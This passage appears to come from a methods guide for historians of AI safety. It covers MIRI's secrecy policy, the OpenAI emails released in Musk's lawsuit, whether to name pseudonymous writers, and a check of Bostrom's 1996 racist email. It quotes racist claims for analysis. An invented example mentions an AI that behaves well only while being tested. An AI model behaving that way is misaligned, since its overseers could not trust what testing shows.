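Soares worried that a good theory of how to aim an AI might also help people build more powerful ones. He thought a discovery like interval arithmetic, which tracks the errors in a calculation but doesn't make computers faster, would be safe to share. But probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, and MIRI couldn't tell in advance which of the two its results would resemble. Researchers had also noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet considered, and reported thinking more freely at closed retreats.

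He also had ordinary reasons. Explaining half-formed ideas took time, and few outsiders seemed to benefit. So the fact that MIRI withheld a result doesn't show that anyone there thought it was dangerous.

Under the policy, MIRI still published some work from its older line of theoretical research, and it listed two forthcoming papers. One, on "inner alignment", came out in 2019 as "Risks from Learned Optimization". The other, by Soares, was on "tiling agents", which concerns how an AI can trust the successors it builds. He had written that it would be out soon, or "at least, eventually".

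Soares expected secrecy to make recruitment, feedback and fundraising harder. MIRI had aimed to hire ten researchers in 2018 and 2019, but *2018 in review* (2019) reported three so far and predicted six to eight by the end of 2019. The shortfall fits his warning, though it could have had other causes. He also expected the policy to speed up research considerably. He and Yudkowsky later felt that their past alignment work had failed, but outsiders can't tell whether secrecy helped or hurt, because they can't see most of the research it covered.

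### Clues to what is missing

| Clue | Example | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgements and notes on authorship | A footnote explains that several MIRI staff wrote the post signed "Nate" | Who contributed which idea |
| Mentions of unpublished work | Soares's paper on tiling agents | Whether the result was correct |
| A sudden silence | MIRI's new research after November 2018 | Whether work stopped or only publication did |
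| Later publication | The Discord conversations | What the editors cut |
| Court disclosure | OpenAI's emails | What neither side wanted to use |

Two participants' memories can give a rough count of private documents. Suppose one person can name 12 drafts that circulated in one year and another can name 10, with four on both lists. The second person named a third of the first person's drafts. If they also named a third of all the drafts, there were about 30 in total (12 × 10 ÷ 4). Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The method assumes the two people heard about drafts independently. Friends tend to see the same ones, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low.

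### The OpenAI emails

The largest release of private messages about the founding of an AI lab came from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. He first sued in February 2024, according to *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026). He claimed that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had funded. The messages came out in stages.

| Date | Who chose the material | What it added |
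|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | OpenAI, to answer the suit | Emails in which Musk backed raising billions |
| November 2024 | Lawyers in the case | Many of the founders' emails from 2015 on |
| December 2024 | OpenAI, to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit | Texts and emails from the 2017 negotiations |
| January 2026 | Lawyers, in filings that the court unsealed | Brockman's journal and parts of depositions |
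| April and May 2026 | Both sides, to persuade a jury | Hundreds of exhibits and live testimony |

Most readers know the earlier emails from Habryka's LessWrong compilation, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Its introduction mentioned only the court case when New Savanna's *In the beginning* (2024) quoted it on 16 November. It now also mentions OpenAI's blog posts, so a reader has to check which of the two sources each email came from.

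#### What the emails revealed about openness

In December 2015 Musk and Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, drafted an announcement that promised to spread AI technology "as broadly as possible". On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is redacted wrote to Musk that sharing everything could be dangerous, and linked to a Slate Star Codex post. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, replied that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open", but that sharing everything was still right in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup" to Sutskever's message.

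In another email, from March 2016, Brockman drafted answers for a fact-checker at *Wired*, one of which said that it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He was therefore prepared within three months to tell a journalist that OpenAI might share less, which makes it harder to conclude that OpenAI hid its plan to become less open. The private emails add Sutskever's explanation that openness helped with hiring. They also show that the founders were discussing an argument from a blog popular with LessWrong readers, which historians could not have established from the blog's comments or traffic.

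The warning to Musk is marked 10:12 AM, in US Central Time. He forwarded it at 8:18 AM, evidently in Pacific Time, which would be six minutes later.

#### How each side's selection misleads

OpenAI (2024) used the headings in its December release to argue its case. Under "November 2015" it quoted Musk's opinion that an ordinary corporation "with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better. In another email from that month, an exhibit described in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), he proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", an American nonprofit. Both emails are real, but someone who read only one of them would be wrong about how settled Musk's opinion was.

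Brockman's journal caused a similar dispute. Swift (2026), in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*, reported entries in which Brockman called it "morally bankrupt" to cut Musk out of the plans for a for-profit company. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking from the journal. According to Lopatto (2026), Brockman said at the trial that he and Sutskever had discussed removing Musk from the board and decided against it because it felt wrong personally. People may use a journal to try out thoughts they then reject, so an entry is good evidence that Brockman considered something but weaker evidence that he intended it.

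#### What the 2026 proceedings added

Three documents matter most for the history of AI safety.

In October 2015, two months before the lab's launch, Altman proposed a "Safety Board" that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, so the founders were already considering limits on openness.

On 1 October 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model that people could run on their own computers. His reason, in the passage Willison (2026) quotes, was that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". A historian with only OpenAI's public statements about openness could not have known of this motive.

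The third is a September 2017 email about Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, told Musk that Altman had said Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan for a for-profit company and had potentially offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. This account passed through two people, one of them in the middle of a negotiation, so it is a good reason to look for Karnofsky's own messages but can't replace them.

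Witnesses' memories added less to the record than the documents did. The Ringer (2026) reported a defense lawyer's estimate that people had said they didn't remember between 150 and 200 times. He blamed nearly all of these on Musk's side, which he was paid to oppose, but many of the questions concerned events at least eight years old. Courts also find less from people who are careful about what they write. The Ringer noted that in the text exchanges with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, all the messages came from the other person.

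Legal procedure also affected which documents became public. *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) describes how Musk's lawyers failed to object to one document and so opened the way to evidence about his attempt to buy OpenAI. Because the defense argued that Musk had sued too late, its lawyers had good reason to look for documents showing what he knew and when. The exhibits therefore probably overrepresent arguments about money and control and underrepresent everyday safety research.

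On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had missed the deadline, and the judge agreed. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict doesn't settle whether the founders broke a promise, so it doesn't confirm either side's interpretation of the emails. A quotation from the emails should give the exhibit number, the release date and the side that introduced the exhibit.

### Claims that nobody was discussing something

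Historians often want to write that nobody was discussing a certain danger in a certain year. How far public silence supports this depends on how likely a discussion was to leave a public trace. Suppose a historian starts out thinking it equally likely that people did and didn't discuss a subject, then searches and finds nothing. The historian would then have good reason to doubt that they discussed it if such discussions usually left a public trace, but little reason if they usually stayed private.

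| Chance that a discussion would have left a public trace | Probability that people discussed it, after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 90%, as on an open list with a full archive | 9% |
| 20%, as in private drafts | 44% |

In the second case the search has hardly changed anything.

Dai wrote in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that early AI safety people had made a clear mistake by "not emphasizing enough (or ignoring)" the possibility that nobody could solve alignment in time without a long pause in AI development. Public posts are enough to test whether they emphasized it too little, since people emphasize a point by making it publicly and often. The word "ignoring" also covers what they said in private, so a single old email raising the possibility could disprove it for the person who wrote the email, but would not show that the idea was common or that it influenced anyone.

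It is safer to name the places searched, as in "I found no discussion of a pause on SL4 or the Extropians list in 2003," because that will still be true if a private message about a pause turns up later.

### Efforts to save private discussions

No public archive seems to collect the private drafts. In reply to Dai, a member of the LessWrong team wrote that Google Docs lacked a button to publish a document together with its comments. The team was considering ways to make LessWrong's editor more like Google Docs, so that organizations could write internal documents there and share them later, but it did not promise to do so soon.

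*Why I prefer public conversations* (2012) argues that public discussion benefits people who weren't part of it, but also credits private messages and emails with some of the author's best insights.

Getting everyone's consent afterwards is slower but can recover more. One LessWrong user planned to summarize an eight-hour in-person conversation that had left little in writing. Before posting the summary publicly, the user intended to let every participant comment on it in a shared document.

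## Deciding whether to name pseudonymous writers

Many people in the early record did not post under their legal names. A historian who identifies one of them has to decide whether to publish that person's name.

| Kind of text | What readers can tell | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Nothing openly links it to the writer's other texts | The survey response on AI risk that a commenter attributed to Yudkowsky |
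| Under a stable pseudonym | One person wrote a series of posts | waitingforgodel's posts on LessWrong |
| Under a pseudonym whose owner is widely known | Many readers also know the legal name | Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex |

A message header rarely shows whether a name is real or a pseudonym. On the Extropians list, "den Otter" could have been a Dutch surname or an invented name. Unless the writer explained the name somewhere, it is best to print it as it appears.

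### Why an identity can matter

Opinions from two accounts are not independent if one person wrote both. A writer who praised an organization may have worked for it. Someone may have proposed an idea under a pseudonym and published it years later under a legal name, and a historian who mistakes the two names for two people could accuse the second of borrowing from the first.

Often readers need to know that two accounts are connected, but not who was behind them. Saying that both belonged to the same person is enough to correct a count of how many people held an opinion. But if one account uses a legal name, saying this also identifies the owner of the other.

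Writers have ordinary reasons for keeping their pseudonyms separate from their real names. In *Still Alive*, a January 2021 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described emails from people who had failed job interviews because of a blog, and from graduate students who found that writing about their own field hurt their careers. He also mentioned a socialist blogger with a similar story and transgender bloggers who had a special interest in not being outed. Readers can't check private emails, but none of these reasons is surprising. They could equally apply to someone who joined SL4 as a student and now works for a bank.

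### The deletion of Slate Star Codex

Scott Alexander, who writes under his real first and middle names, is a psychiatrist in California whose blog covered science, medicine, politics and AI. In June 2020 Cade Metz, a technology reporter for the *New York Times*, was preparing an article about the blog. Alexander (2020) wrote that Metz had promised a "mostly positive piece", partly about the blog's early warnings on the coronavirus, but had discovered his surname and would print it. On 22 June Alexander replaced all 1,557 posts with one explaining why.

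His two main reasons were that patients who could read his daily thoughts would find it harder to treat him as their psychiatrist, and that he had already received death threats.

Alexander's later accounts of how his pseudonym began don't agree. In January 2021 he wrote that he had first blogged under his real name, that an interviewer for a psychiatry job had found the blog and questioned his professionalism, and that he had then deleted it and started again under a pseudonym. A few weeks later, he wrote in *Statement on New York Times Article* that he had started a blog in college under his first and middle names "to stay anonymous" and had continued it ever since. The January version is probably more accurate, because it is more detailed and includes something that weakened his case, namely that his real name had once been attached to his blogging. The February statement was a short summary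 for new readers coming from the newspaper.

### What the newspaper argued

The *Times* said little publicly. Jackson (2020), in *Why is the New York Times threatening to reveal blogger Scott Alexander's true identity?*, quotes its statement that it aims to give readers "all the accurate and relevant information we can" about newsworthy or influential people. Alexander said that Metz had cited a policy of naming the people in a story. The *Times* had strict rules on anonymous sources, which it had tightened in 2016, but Jackson points out that they mainly concern people who comment on something other than themselves.

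The *Times* had also made exceptions. Reason's *The New York Times's Inconsistent Standards Drove Slate Star Codex To Self-Cancel* notes that a recent profile of a socialist podcast had named one of its hosts only by his pseudonym, Virgil Texas, although his legal name was easy to find. Four *Times* journalists wrote to Alexander to explain the rules, and each explained them differently. So policy alone doesn't explain the plan to name him, even if the reporter and his editor believed it did.

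Metz gave a fuller defense almost four years later to ZMD, in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. He argued that the blog's influence made its author worth writing about, and that in that case a newspaper withholds facts only for a very good reason, such as danger in a war zone. As evidence of the blog's influence, he mentioned that it appeared in OpenAI's reply to Musk's lawsuit. He considered psychiatric ethics Alexander's concern, not the paper's. He had also found the surname in under five minutes, and thought leaving out something so obvious would defeat the paper's purpose.

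The argument that Alexander's surname could be found in five minutes is weaker than it sounds, because Metz started with the blog and looked for the surname, while a patient starts with the surname and may not know the blog exists. Alexander admitted that his security was poor, but he had tried to make sure that a patient or employer who searched for his name would not immediately find the blog. An article in a major newspaper that included both names would have made the blog easy to find from such a search.

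### Alexander's disclosure and the article of February 2021

The protest made his surname better known. In an update that September (SSC Podcast, 2020), he reported that people were posting it all over Twitter to harass him. By then the *Times* had neither published the article nor promised to leave his name out.

Over the following months he took advice on security and left his job, partly because people had been calling his employer to try to get him fired. In January 2021 he began a new blog, Astral Codex Ten, and ended his first long post with his full name, Scott Siskind. The *Times* published Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", on 13 February. Metz had said that he would print the name, but Alexander published it first, so it is wrong to write that the article revealed who he was.

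The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* insists that whether the article was fair is a separate question. In the passage that caused the most anger, Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself" with Charles Murray, who proposed a link between race and IQ. In the relevant post, Alexander agreed with Murray that retraining would not rescue many poor workers and that a guaranteed income might. His paragraph touches on heredity and class but not race, so it poorly supports what readers would infer from Metz's sentence. Metz told ZMD that the sentence was true and that he had more reporting to support it than he had printed.

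Alexander also changed his mind about the paper's motives. In January he thought the most likely explanation was a rule that some editors applied more rigidly than others, and he apologized for giving the paper less than a day's warning before deleting the blog. In February, after reading the article, he called the article retaliation. Neither statement rests on direct knowledge of what the editors decided. The Scholar's Stage said naming him was wrong but called revenge implausible, and quoted the writer Elizabeth Spiers, who doubted that anyone at the paper thought about him much.

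### Which side had the better case

Alexander and the *Times* disagreed most deeply about whether naming a pseudonymous writer or withholding the name needs justification. Alexander believed that writers have a right to a pseudonym unless a strong public interest overrides it, while Metz believed that journalists have a duty to publish unless there is a strong reason not to. Other journalists told Alexander that unmasking influential people was a long journalistic tradition, citing the search for Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin. Alexander replied that most people never set out to be influential. They start a small blog, it gains readers, and by this argument they lose their protection without having done anything to forfeit it.

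In the same Astral Codex Ten post, he conceded that anonymity had let him feel "safe and comfortable" but probably wasn't necessary to keep him alive. Under *My Interview With Cade Metz* on LessWrong, one reader argued that none of the harms he had feared had happened, and that he was now better off. Another replied that he had taken expensive precautions, including leaving his job. The second argument is better, because the outcome after he took precautions can't show how large the risk would have been without them.

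The *Times* had good reasons to write about the blog and much weaker ones to print the surname. *Reason* suggested asking whether the story depended on who Alexander was, which is a useful test. It would have if, for example, he had invented his medical training. A history of AI safety almost never depends on who he is. The 2016 email that pointed Elon Musk to a Slate Star Codex post is evidence of the blog's reach, and "Scott Alexander" is enough to identify the blog's author.

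### What research ethics and the law add

AI safety is a young field, and most of the people on its early mailing lists are still alive. Its historians therefore can't rely on the contrast The Scholar's Stage draws between journalists, who deal with living people, and historians, whose arguments are academic.

The best-known ethical advice comes from the Association of Internet Researchers, an international body of scholars. Its *Internet Research: Ethical Guidelines 3.0* (2020) treats ethics as a series of judgments to make at each stage of a project, including publication, rather than a single approval at the start. Under the 2012 version, researchers have a greater duty to protect writers who are more vulnerable, a principle that is easy to apply to old lists. The Association doesn't treat public access as settling the ethical question, because people often post publicly with a small audience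 in mind.

Amy Bruckman, a computer scientist who studies online communities, described four levels of disguise in *Studying the Amateur Artist* (2002).

| Level | Names | Exact quotations | Use for a historian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Real names or pseudonyms, with permission | Yes | Writers who want credit |
| Light | The site is named, the people are not | Yes, without harmful details | Routine remarks |
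| Moderate | A mixture of light and heavy | Depends on the case | Personal remarks that matter to the argument |
| Heavy | Neither the site nor the people | Not if a search would find them | Rarely practical |

At the heaviest level of disguise, a researcher may add false details to mislead anyone looking for the person. Historians can't do that without damaging the record. Bruckman also saw that some people online are more like amateur artists than experimental subjects, and that hiding their names deprives them of credit for their work.

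The main American rules on research with human subjects exclude biography and historical scholarship about particular people, so a university ethics board may never review a history project, and the historian has to raise these questions alone.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to public posts, including pseudonymous ones if somebody could reasonably identify the writer. It makes allowances for historical research but requires safeguards, such as using no more personal data than the work needs and removing names where they aren't necessary. It also requires countries to balance privacy against academic and journalistic expression, and the resulting rules differ by country.

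### How a quotation identifies its author

Readers can often find a post by searching for a sentence quoted exactly from it, and a link in the footnote takes them there directly. The post shows the writer's pseudonym, which leads to a profile and perhaps to hundreds of other messages, including one about the writer's town or illness. Replacing the pseudonym with "one subscriber" does nothing to prevent this.

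If a writer needs protection, paraphrasing the post and giving only the list and the year is safer than quoting a distinctive phrase exactly. The historian can keep the full reference privately for an editor or reviewer to check. The usual advice to quote such phrases exactly still holds for writers who need no protection.

Old posts may also be easier to find now than their authors expected. The archive of the Extropians list, for example, was missing from Google for years. Someone who posted there in 1998 was writing in public, but not for an employer who might search for their name decades later.

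Language models have weakened pseudonyms further. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) found that models could match pseudonymous accounts to people far more successfully than earlier software. In the best result, the system found about two-thirds of the correct matches, and nine in ten of its answers were right. That is accurate enough to endanger many writers, but not for a historian to print a name, since one identification in ten would be wrong. Paraphrasing a post also protects its writer less than it used to, because small personal details can identify someone even when the wording has changed. The safest course is to leave out any detail that the argument doesn't need.

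### Five questions before printing a name

1. Did the writer make the identity public? A signed statement or a profile with both names counts. A leak, a newspaper article or an opponent's post does not, however many people have read it.
2. Does the argument need the name? If it needs only an employer, a profession or the fact that two accounts had one owner, print that and stop there.
3. What harm could follow? Consider what someone who starts from the legal name would newly find, and whether it would affect a job, a family or the writer's safety. A writer's age at the time matters too.
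4. Is the pseudonym enough? It usually is, and it gives the writer credit under the name that he or she chose. But a pseudonym that the writer has used elsewhere may itself lead to the legal name.
5. Can the writer be asked? Write privately, and avoid putting both names in a message that a colleague might open. Allow weeks for an answer. Silence is not permission.

A yes to the first question usually settles whether a name *may* appear. The second still decides whether it should.

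### Two invented list members

Both of the following people are invented, though their situations are realistic.

"Halyard" was an adult who posted to a public mailing list from 1999 to 2002. He repeatedly argued that one start-up's computer chips would soon lead to human-level AI. A former colleague's memoir mentions in passing that Halyard worked at the start-up, and gives his legal name.

Halyard never published the connection himself, so the answer to the first question is no. The argument has to mention his employment, because it changes how much weight his praise deserves, but it doesn't need his legal name. If the company had 400 employees, a historian can write "Halyard, who worked for the company, praised its chips". If it had only four, that sentence would come close to identifying him, and "Halyard, who had a financial interest" is better. Citing the memoir's title in a footnote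 would reveal his name, so the historian should write to him first. If he agrees to the mention of his job but not his name, the account can be specific about the conflict of interest and still refer to him only by his pseudonym.

"Sorrel" was 15 when she joined the same list in 2001. In one message she objected that an AI might behave well only while its makers were testing it. She wrote this years before the academic who usually gets credit for the idea. In other messages she described her depression. At 20 she put her legal name and pseudonym together on a homepage. She later took the page down, but a snapshot survives. She is now a schoolteacher.

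Here the first answer is less clear, because she published the connection as an adult and then withdrew it, and an old snapshot can't show that she would agree today. To support the claim about priority, the historian needs the date and content of her message, but not her name or her illness. An exact quotation would lead a pupil's parent to the pseudonym and from there to the messages about depression. Until she replies, the historian should paraphrase the objection, attribute it to "a subscriber" in 2001, and leave out her age unless it matters to the argument.

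Someone who wrote a message under a pseudonym as a minor may well want credit for it as an adult. That decision is hers, not her parents' or the list owner's. If she wants to be named, the historian can name her for that one message, after warning her that readers will be able to find her others.

### Withdrawn posts and writers who have died

Traces of a deleted post can show that it existed, but whether to quote it depends partly on why the writer deleted it. Alexander removed his blog as a protest and later went back to writing, so quoting one of his old essays does him no new harm. Someone who quietly deleted every message about a divorce probably wanted people to stop reading them. In that case, the historian should use the text only if the argument fails without it, and should then paraphrase it and not link to a surviving copy. The GDPR lets people ask for their data to be erased,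 but makes an exception where erasure would seriously impair historical research. That exception is a stronger justification for keeping research notes than for publishing an embarrassing paragraph.

The GDPR doesn't cover the dead, although individual countries may protect their data. A dead writer can no longer lose a job, but naming them could still affect living relatives, patients and correspondents. The family or executor can explain what the writer wanted, but a friend's obituary that links the two names doesn't show that the writer chose to link them. If the writer kept the two names separate for life, a history should use only the pseudonym unless its argument depends on the writer's identity.

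Researchers can also easily be wrong about who has died. Most people who stopped posting on the old lists had lost interest, and someone who last posted in 2003 may still be reachable by email.

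## Checking an old post that returns in a present controversy

In August 1996, Nick Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student in London, sent a racist message to the Extropians mailing list. When the message became news in January 2023, he was a well-known Oxford philosopher and the director of the Future of Humanity Institute. In the dispute that followed, he and his critics made claims about the message that the archive doesn't fully support.

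### How the message became news

Bostrom wrote that Black people are more stupid than white people, and that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He explained that he meant a lower average IQ, and that he didn't dislike Black people or think it fair to treat them badly. He said most people would hear the sentence as an expression of hatred, and he used a racial slur to put that hatred into words.

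Émile Torres came across the message in 2022 while working on articles about eugenics and longtermism, a movement that aims to make humanity's long-run future go as well as possible. Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist who now criticizes the movement. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres describes writing to everyone in the thread to ask whether the message was authentic, which one person confirmed. Torres also asked Anders Sandberg, a longtime collaborator of Bostrom's, who thought it was probably authentic and then apparently told Bostrom.

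Bostrom published the passage himself, including the slur, before Torres could. In *Apology for an Old Email*, dated 9 January 2023, he wrote that he had heard somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing material, and that he wanted to get ahead of any smear campaign. He called the message disgusting and apologized "unreservedly".

The press reported it within days. Gault and Pearson (2023) covered it for Vice on 12 January in *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email*. Oxford told reporters that it was investigating and that it condemned the views in the message, according to The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email*. Cherwell, a student newspaper, published the fullest local account, *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*. On 13 January the Faculty of Philosophy rejected "both the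 views themselves and the abhorrent language". A Black philosophy student told the paper she was terrified that someone who could have taught her would suggest her race made her less intelligent.

Bostrom later added part of the investigation's outcome, dated 10 August 2023, to the page with his apology. The university told him that it did not consider him a racist or think he held racist views, and that it believed his apology was sincere. Unlike readers of the archive, the investigators could presumably question him, so their conclusion deserves some weight. But the extract gives little of their reasoning, and Bostrom chose what to quote.

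### Finding the message and comparing copies

Bostrom's message is in the thread "Offending People's Minds" in the diyhpl.us copy of the archive. He sent it about a month after the public archive opened, so the list's earlier privacy rule didn't cover it. A search for "Nick Bostrom" could easily miss it, because he signed it "Niklas Bostrom". Two days later he signed another message "Nicholas Bostrom", and one subscriber called him "Nilas Bostrum".

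The table compares three short passages in the archive with the versions that most people read in 2023.

| Copy | His opinion of the sentence | On treating people badly | The words in quotation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | "and think it is true" | "thought that it is fair" | One mark missing before "stupid" |
| Truthdig | "and think it is true" | "thought that it is fair" | Same mark missing |
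| Cherwell | "and think it is true" | "thought it is fair" | Mark supplied |
| The Daily Beast | "and I think it is true" | "thought it is fair" | Mark supplied |

None of these differences changes the meaning, but they suggest where each writer got the text. Torres's version matches the archive. The other two both omit a "that" and correct a quotation mark, probably because both reporters copied the passage from Bostrom's apology. Only The Daily Beast has the extra "I". The archive is the best source for an exact quotation.

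Where a quotation stops matters more. The Daily Beast's extract ends with the slur, but Bostrom made his main point in the paragraph that followed.

### What Bostrom was answering

The thread grew out of an argument about how Extropians should talk to outsiders. David Musick had warned people who kept their limitations that "ultimately, they will cost you your existence". On 20 August, More, who ran the Extropy Institute, agreed with another member that such wording would put people off, and reported that outsiders were again calling the movement a cult.

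Two days later, Musick (1996) defended himself in *Offending People's Minds*. He opposed insulting people, but he thought that stating a strange idea bluntly could shock them into thinking about it. Bostrom replied that he too enjoyed "repugnant" formulations if they were logically correct, and gave the racist sentence as his example. In his last paragraph, he warned that this style might work badly with people outside the list.

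Someone who reads only the worst lines will miss that he was advising caution, but the context doesn't excuse the message. He presented the sentence as something he believed, and he advised caution because bluntness might not persuade people and might cause the speaker "some personal damage". He still thought it "laudable" to accustom people to "the offensiveness of truth".

Other subscribers objected at once. Sarah Marr called it naive to think anyone could take "stupid" as an objective term, and worried about the damage to Extropianism. Fred Moulton objected to using the sentence as an example of a "truth", and suggested that people who wanted offensive truths choose ones about themselves. In a separate reply to Musick, Marr argued that giving offense was generally pointless, because people who can treat a blunt claim as an intellectual challenge would also listen to a polite one, and everyone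 else would just get angry.

### The apology "within 24 hours"

In 2023 Bostrom wrote that he had apologized for the message "within 24 hours". The messages discussed here neither confirm this nor rule it out.

The first difficulty is dating Bostrom's message. Its archived time is equivalent to 15:53 GMT on 24 August, but Marr's reply is dated about 19 hours before that and Moulton's about ten. Bostrom's clock was probably a day fast, because otherwise Marr's and Moulton's clocks would both have to be slow.

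On 25 August Marr answered a second message from Bostrom, which she timed at 14:23 GMT that day, 22 and a half hours after the first. If his clock was wrong by the same amount both times, he sent the second message within the 24 hours. If somebody had corrected the clock in between, the real gap was nearly two days. Marr quoted only a little of the message, in which Bostrom agreed that "stupid" was an emotive word but argued that the emotion might wear off if people used the word as if it had none. That is a defense, not an apology. The rest of the message is the first place to look for the apology, though he may have sent it separately.

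Bostrom's next messages are easier to interpret. On 26 August he wrote that he would hate to give up "the most expressive part of my language" because other people used emotive words instead of arguments. On 30 August, in lines quoted by Eric Watt Forste, Bostrom asked whether a reader had taken his sentence to be about all Black people. Forste replied that anyone who insisted on speaking in easily misunderstood ways would "get trouble".

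So, about a week after the first message, Bostrom was still explaining what the sentence meant. He may have apologized for the slur or the tone by then, but he seems unlikely to have withdrawn the claim itself. The evidence therefore doesn't support writing that he "disowned the message within a day".

### What the message shows about his views in 2023

The message is strong evidence of what Bostrom believed in August 1996, because he stated the belief outright and returned to it on other days. It is much weaker evidence of what he believed at 49. Torres's case that Bostrom still held the same view depends mainly on the apology and on what Bostrom published between the message and the apology.

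In the apology, Bostrom rejected the whole message and singled out the slur, but he didn't explain which of its claims he had stopped believing. He wrote that the question of whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups was outside his field and that he would leave the debate to others. Torres, who wrote that there is no evidence for such genetic differences, took this answer as a sign that Bostrom still thought white people more intelligent. It is a weak sign, because someone who believed that, someone who was unsure and someone who wanted to avoid the subject could all have given the same answer.

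Torres also cites a 2002 article in which Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" among the risks to humanity, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children. The passage Torres quotes doesn't mention race, but Torres infers a racial meaning from the birth rates of the time. According to Vice, Bostrom added that the trend might not continue, or that genetic engineering might offset it. Torres acknowledges that Bostrom has also written that racism is unacceptable, but thinks the rest of the record contradicts this.

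Torres wrongly claimed in Truthdig that Bostrom's message expressed the view that Black people are less intelligent "for genetic reasons". Bostrom gave no cause. An EA Forum post, *Does EA understand how to apologize for things*, pointed this out and criticized him for bringing up genetics and eugenics in his apology, which set off arguments about race across the internet. Torres has a plausible explanation for why Bostrom raised these subjects, which is that Torres was preparing articles about eugenics. If Bostrom knew that, he was probably answering criticism he expected rather than making an unprompted confession.

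Bostrom's defenders are right that people can change in 26 years. Sandberg wrote that the message did not match the views and behavior he had seen over 25 years. That is useful testimony, though it comes from a friend and co-author. He also argued that the message had become more offensive as attitudes changed. Even if that is true in general, it is a poor defense here, because Bostrom had picked the sentence as an example of something repugnant, and people on the list objected immediately.

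In the EA Forum discussion *Linkpost Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, one commenter doubted that the apology was sincere because Bostrom never explained what had changed his mind. Another thought the opening of the 1996 email, about his taste for repugnant formulations, made it fairly clear why he had written it. That may explain the email's style, but it doesn't show what he later thought of the claim.

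They also disagreed about whether it matters how the message was found. Bostrom suspected malice, while Torres described finding it by accident during research. Either way, the message is genuine, because Bostrom admitted writing it. But how it was found does affect whether it can be treated as typical. Bostrom called it "the very worst of the worst" of his contributions, so it can't show how he usually wrote. A researcher would have to read all his messages to the list to learn that.

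A history might fairly say, "In August 1996 Bostrom made a racist claim about intelligence and defended its wording for several days. In 2023 he repudiated the message without explaining which of its claims he now rejected."

### Checking a second quotation in six steps

Torres quotes another list member as evidence that Bostrom wasn't alone. According to Truthdig, a participant called "Den Otter" ended one email by saying that their greatest wish was "the separation of the white and black races".

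That sentence appears to come from a speech Abraham Lincoln gave in 1858. People on mailing lists often end their emails with a quotation. Den Otter may have agreed with the line or may have wanted to embarrass Lincoln's admirers. A researcher has to read the message to find out. The same six steps work for any old post that comes back in a controversy.

1. Locate the message. Torres's text gives a name and a closing line but no date, so the best start is to search both Dai's mirror and the diyhpl.us copy for a few of the exact words.

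2. Read the whole thread. Torres notes that some subscribers objected to the line. Their replies may show whether they took it as den Otter's own opinion or as a quotation.

3. Compare copies. Software that extracts the text of a web page can drop very short lines. One plain-text extract of Bostrom's message has lost the word "sentence" after "Take for example the following", but Marr's quotation preserves it. If Lincoln's name was alone on the line below den Otter's quotation, the same fault would make the words look like his.

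4. Look for follow-ups, including under misspelled subjects. Forste's reply to Bostrom has "peaople's" in its subject line, so a search for the correct title would miss it. If den Otter's emails on other subjects end with the same quotation, it was part of his signature and not a comment on that thread.

5. Ask who selected the message, and how. Torres was investigating links between longtermism and eugenics. That is a legitimate purpose, but examples collected for it can't show how common such messages were.

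6. Decide whether the message is evidence about a person, the list or the whole field. Torres also quotes a 1997 text in which a student group, the MIT Extropians, called women and minority students at MIT less intelligent on average. That is evidence about the group, and about the list only if its authors were active there.

Bostrom's message is some evidence about the list, because he expected "many other persons on this list" to appreciate his style, but Marr and Moulton plainly didn't appreciate his example. Earlier that month, More had doubted that the movement's statement of principles needed a passage against racism, because it set out what Extropians were for, not what they were "against". Burch, another member, agreed and suggested dealing with the subject in essays. Their exchange shows that the leaders discussed racism as something they opposed, but it doesn't show how often other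 members expressed it.

Conclusions about the whole field need much more evidence. Torres uses the label TESCREAL for a group of movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (Sirius, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*). In Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics*, Torres calls the 1996 message the "point of departure" for the claim that longtermism continues the eugenics tradition. The message shows that one of longtermism's founders once held a racist belief. To show that the movement inherited it, a historian would need later texts by many longtermists, chosen without knowing their contents.

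*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critical reply in Asterisk, says Torres has a different main reason for calling these movements dangerous, which is their members' fondness for wild thought experiments and what those might imply about how to act. That argument depends on published philosophy, so more old emails would add little to it, and a good explanation for every email wouldn't refute it.
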